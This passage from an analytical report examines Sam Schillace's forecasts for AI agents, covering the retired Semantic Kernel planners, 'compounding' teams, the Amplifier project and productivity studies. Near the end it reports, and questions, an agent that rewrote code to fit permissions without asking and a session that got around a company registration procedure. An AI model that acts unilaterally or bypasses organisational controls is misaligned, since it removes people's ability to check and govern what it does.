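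A shared agent would make approval more complicated. The command for approving a stage in *Creating Custom Recipes* specifies the session and the stage, but not who is approving. That is fine when the user is the only person concerned. In the hotel example, the traveler had already agreed, but the policy required the manager's approval. O'Reilly suggests borrowing from Unix, which sets separate permissions for a file's owner, a group and everyone else. An approval gate could use the same kind of list, so that the software checks who has consented before it continues.

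## How far does he expect agents to go, and how have his expectations held up?

Schillace seldom puts dates on his expectations. Mostly he gives builders advice that rests on a forecast. In Law 1, the clearest case, he tells them not to write code for anything the model can do, because the model will get better and the code will not.

Microsoft's commentary on the Laws makes the advice more cautious than it sounds. According to the commentary, what a builder can get the model to do "reliably now" will work even better as models develop. So the law isn't advice to give the model a job it does badly today and wait for an upgrade. The commentary also includes planning among the abilities a program should use, yet a year later Schillace was telling people that the model is bad at planning and that code should do it. He still expected models to improve, but he had stopped relying on them for planning.

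In the 2024 Latent Space interview, he said he thought agents were not yet very useful and that you couldn't turn them loose on anything interesting "for very long". His remedy was to have the model write a short plan and reliable code carry it out, which he thought was the likely path "for a little while, at least". When he wrote the Laws, he thought half of them were probably wrong. By 2024 he thought they had all held up pretty well, though he said he was "just guessing along with everybody else".

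In March 2025, METR, a research organization that tests AI agents, found that the best model of the time completed about half of the software tasks that take a skilled person an hour. It also found that the length of task models could complete half the time had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019. So Schillace's description was fair for 2024. If that growth continued, the length would reach a full working day by the end of 2026, but somebody would still have to check which tasks the agent had completed.

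### What happened to Semantic Kernel's planners

Semantic Kernel, the orchestrator Schillace began, is a good test of Law 1 because Microsoft kept removing parts of it as models improved. Early versions came with experimental "planners", which combined a prompt to get a multi-step plan from the model with code to carry out the plan.

In December 2023, Microsoft (2023) left three of these planners out of version 1.0. It called them revolutionary for their time but didn't want new developers to pick up old techniques by accident. In July 2024, Microsoft's *The future of Planners in Semantic Kernel* (2024) explained that function calling could now do the planners' work. With function calling, as in the calendar example, the model requests one tool at a time and gets each result before it chooses the next. One such request replaced the simplest planner, and a series of them replaced the one based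 on ReAct. Microsoft then retired one of the two newer planners that had replaced the earlier three, in favor of what it called "vanilla" function calling. It later withdrew the other, Handlebars, because function calling was more reliable.

The Handlebars planner had the model write a whole plan as a template, which a program then ran. This is very close to the short plan and separate executor that Schillace recommended in 2024. He called that approach robust "for now", and the qualification mattered because models soon became good enough at choosing one step at a time that developers often didn't need the written plan.

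The software still had to describe the functions to the model, run them and return the results. Microsoft Agent Framework, which succeeded Semantic Kernel in late 2025, also lets a programmer fix the order of steps in a workflow, save checkpoints and pause for a person. Better models no longer need code to help them choose the next step. Code is still needed to make sure a step happens, such as waiting for a manager's approval, and it is hard to see how better models could replace it, since it has to enforce the step whatever the model does.

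Scores on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real problems from open-source software projects, show how much the code around a model can still contribute. According to *Agentic AI in the Software Development Lifecycle* (2026), the leading system solved about 2% of the problems in October 2023 and 78.4% by April 2026, while systems that don't work as agents had leveled off near 20%. Several of the later jumps came with new models, so the review goes too far in crediting the surrounding code with most of the gain. A fairer reading is that the models needed a way to run programs and read the errors, and that better models then used it more effectively. This loop is general and contains no plan for any particular problem, so it doesn't go out of date as the planners did.

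### Teams that build their own tools

In June 2025, Schillace extended his forecast beyond software. He wrote in the subtitle of *Pixels are free now* that software was following the path of media and that "others will follow too", but he gave no date.

Schillace made his boldest claim in the letter *I have seen the compounding teams*, which *The Compounding Teams* (2026), a chapter of an online book, dates to 28 September 2025. According to the chapter, he had twice in one week come across teams at Microsoft that had shipped products with users and revenue and had not touched code directly for months. They had built a framework around a model and given it access to their files, version history and deployment systems. One team joked that reviewing code was a firing offense because the reviewer was getting in the tool's way.

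There are two reasons to read the chapter with some caution. It equates a budget of $1,000 per engineer per day with $15,000 a month for a team of five, which would actually be over $100,000. It also presents Schillace as an outside observer of these teams, but Steve Newman (2025), in *Hyperproductivity*, calls him the manager of the Amplifier team, one of the main examples of the style. Newman co-founded Writely with Schillace, so he isn't a distant observer either, but he is the more skeptical of the two.

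Newman explains that a compounding team spends much of the week using its AI tools to improve those same tools for next week's work, so the improvements accumulate, whereas an ordinary team uses AI to finish this week's work. The programmer Jesse Vincent, for example, wrote down his habits as "skills", instructions that an agent can load when it needs them. One of the first was a skill for creating skills. When Vincent describes a new way of working, the agent writes it up, finds a task that it fails without the new skill, then checks whether it succeeds with it. Without that check, the collection could fill up with advice that makes no difference.

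Amplifier's team works similarly. When a user keeps giving an agent the same correction, the system can turn it into a lasting instruction or tool. Brian Krabach, the lead engineer, lists tools that process transcripts and extract knowledge, many of them made to improve Amplifier. His colleague Paul Payne called the result "a type of exponential productivity".

This complicates Law 1, which Schillace based in 2023 on the premise that code doesn't get better. In a compounding team it does, because the agents keep rewriting it, and a better model can improve tools that an older one made. The advice that people should avoid writing code by hand still holds, but the team may end up with a great deal of code.

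Whether the growth is exponential depends on how much of the job the tools can speed up. Suppose a team's tools make its work 5% faster every week. The table compares three cases: the team gains 5% of its original speed each week, the gain compounds, or the gain compounds but a fifth of the original work, such as deciding what to build and checking that it is right, never gets faster.

| After | Fixed weekly gain | Compounding gain | Compounding gain on four-fifths of the work |
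|---|---|---|---|
| 10 weeks | 1.5 times as fast | 1.6 | 1.4 |
| 26 weeks | 2.3 | 3.6 | 2.4 |
| 52 weeks | 3.6 | 12.6 | 3.8 |
| 104 weeks | 6.2 | 160 | 4.9 |

In the last column, the team can never become more than five times as fast, however good its tools are. For the first half-year, though, its growth would look much like that of a team with no limit, and most reports of compounding come from projects not much older than that. Schillace seems to have seen this difficulty. *The Compounding Teams* quotes him as writing that the bottleneck was never productivity and "was always coherence", meaning whether all the pieces fit together. In that case, the gains will last only if agents also get better at keeping a large project consistent. The tools also need upkeep, because a thousand skills could clog the context as accumulated memories clogged his early agents.

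### What Amplifier's contributors report

Two presentations from early 2026 describe what the approach produced. *We Severely Underestimate What AI Agents Can Do* (2026) reports that, that January, people gave Amplifier a test account for Microsoft 365, a suite of office services, and asked it to connect itself. Amplifier had no existing code for the job, but from one prompt, in about an hour, it produced at least 11 source files, three ways of signing in, and functions that could read and send e-mail, list calendar events, look up users, search shared documents and post messages in Teams, Microsoft's chat program.

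In a second week, participants created five user accounts for agents and a program that watched for messages mentioning them. Teams split the name "Amplifier Agent 1" into three mentions, which the program failed to recognize. Amplifier found the cause, changed the code to check the user's ID instead of the displayed name, and tested the fix.

The presentation reports a 100% success rate in both weeks, but doesn't give the number of participants or define success. According to its notes, the rate comes from participants' accounts, not formal measurement, and the project's version history contains no sign of a formal event. The presentation names no author but lists Schillace and Marc Goodner as the main contributors, so the evidence comes from people close to the project.

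The people also went through Microsoft's administration site, granting permissions and pasting in whatever Amplifier asked for. Once, the permissions they granted didn't match the code Amplifier had written, so it rewrote the code to fit them without asking. The presentation describes this as a success. Under Law 6, the mismatch might have been a reason to stop, because the user could have wanted something else or granted the wrong access by mistake. A wrong guess in a test account would have done very little harm.

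Even with these caveats, the result is a large improvement on the agents of 2024 that got stuck complimenting each other. Nobody wrote a code exoskeleton for the job. The model made a large planning decision by choosing the architecture, and apparently chose well enough for the program to work. But an hour's work on a new program in an empty account isn't enough to support the presentation's conclusion that the bottleneck is people's imagination about what to ask for.

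The other case, *Compound* (2026), follows one developer through four hours with Amplifier in February. In the first hour, Amplifier set up a small computer to handle 54 projects previously scattered across four devices. It then adjusted the new machine's settings and fixed several faults in them, made an 11-slide presentation through six rounds of criticism, and built a way to read and send Teams messages with their links intact. It saved the Teams method as a skill so that later sessions could use it without another explanation.

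The account has no named author and no comparison with how long the work would have taken otherwise. Success meant that each thing worked when the developer tried it. Only the saved skill compounds in Newman's sense. The rest of the gain came from keeping four hours of history in one context, which is lost when the session ends. Microsoft's official route to the messages required a registration that company procedure blocked, and the session produced a way around it. The presentation treats the procedure as red tape. It may have been, but an agent that is good at getting past obstacles will also get past some that people put there on purpose.

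### Whether the gains show up elsewhere

Newman believed that the compounding teams were experiencing something real, and admitted that they had shaken his confidence that full automation of software engineering was years away. But he still expected limits. As far as he knew, all the teams were working on small, new projects, while most programmers maintain big, old systems. The largest project the Amplifier team had reported was Amplifier itself. The teams also chose tasks that suited their tools, and they may have been exceptional even before they used AI. Many found the work exhausting, because any routine they settled into became the next thing to automate.

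Participants' impressions are a weak guide to the size of the gain, as METR showed in a randomized trial in early 2025. Sixteen experienced developers worked on 246 real tasks in open-source projects they knew well, and METR randomly allowed or barred AI tools for each task. The developers expected the tools to cut their time by 24%. They took 19% longer with the tools, but afterward they still believed that AI had cut their time by 20%.

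That trial doesn't refute Schillace, because the developers were using AI within their existing way of working, on the mature projects that Newman had in mind, and with tools that are now well out of date. METR's follow-up with newer tools suggested a speed-up, but METR considered the estimate unreliable, partly because many developers no longer wanted to do tasks without AI. The gap between perceived and measured speed in the original trial is still a good reason not to rely on a success rate reported by participants.

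Larger studies find uneven gains. *Spec-Driven Development for Agentic Software Engineering* (2026) cites a report by the software company Faros AI on more than 10,000 developers in 1,255 teams. Adopting AI was associated with 21% more completed tasks per developer and 98% more merged pull requests (proposed changes that a project accepts), but also with 91% more time spent reviewing those changes and 9% more defects per developer. Teams that adopt AI may differ in other ways, so AI may not have caused these differences, but they are roughly what you would expect if agents speed up the writing of code and leave people to check it. The compounding teams' answer is to stop reading code and rely on automated tests. This risks missing serious bugs, as Amplifier's own review recipe did when it passed a change that stopped users from starting a session.

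In October 2025, Payne expected that it would take "months, not years" before people with no programming experience could have AI build whatever software they needed. The Microsoft 365 sessions give this some support, since the participants reportedly wrote no code. *The Compounding Teams* describes a study in *Science* by Daniotti and colleagues that points the other way. The study covered over 30 million recorded code changes by about 160,000 developers. Less experienced programmers used AI for 37% of their code, compared with 27% for experienced ones, but only the experienced programmers became measurably more productive, recording changes 6.2% more often.
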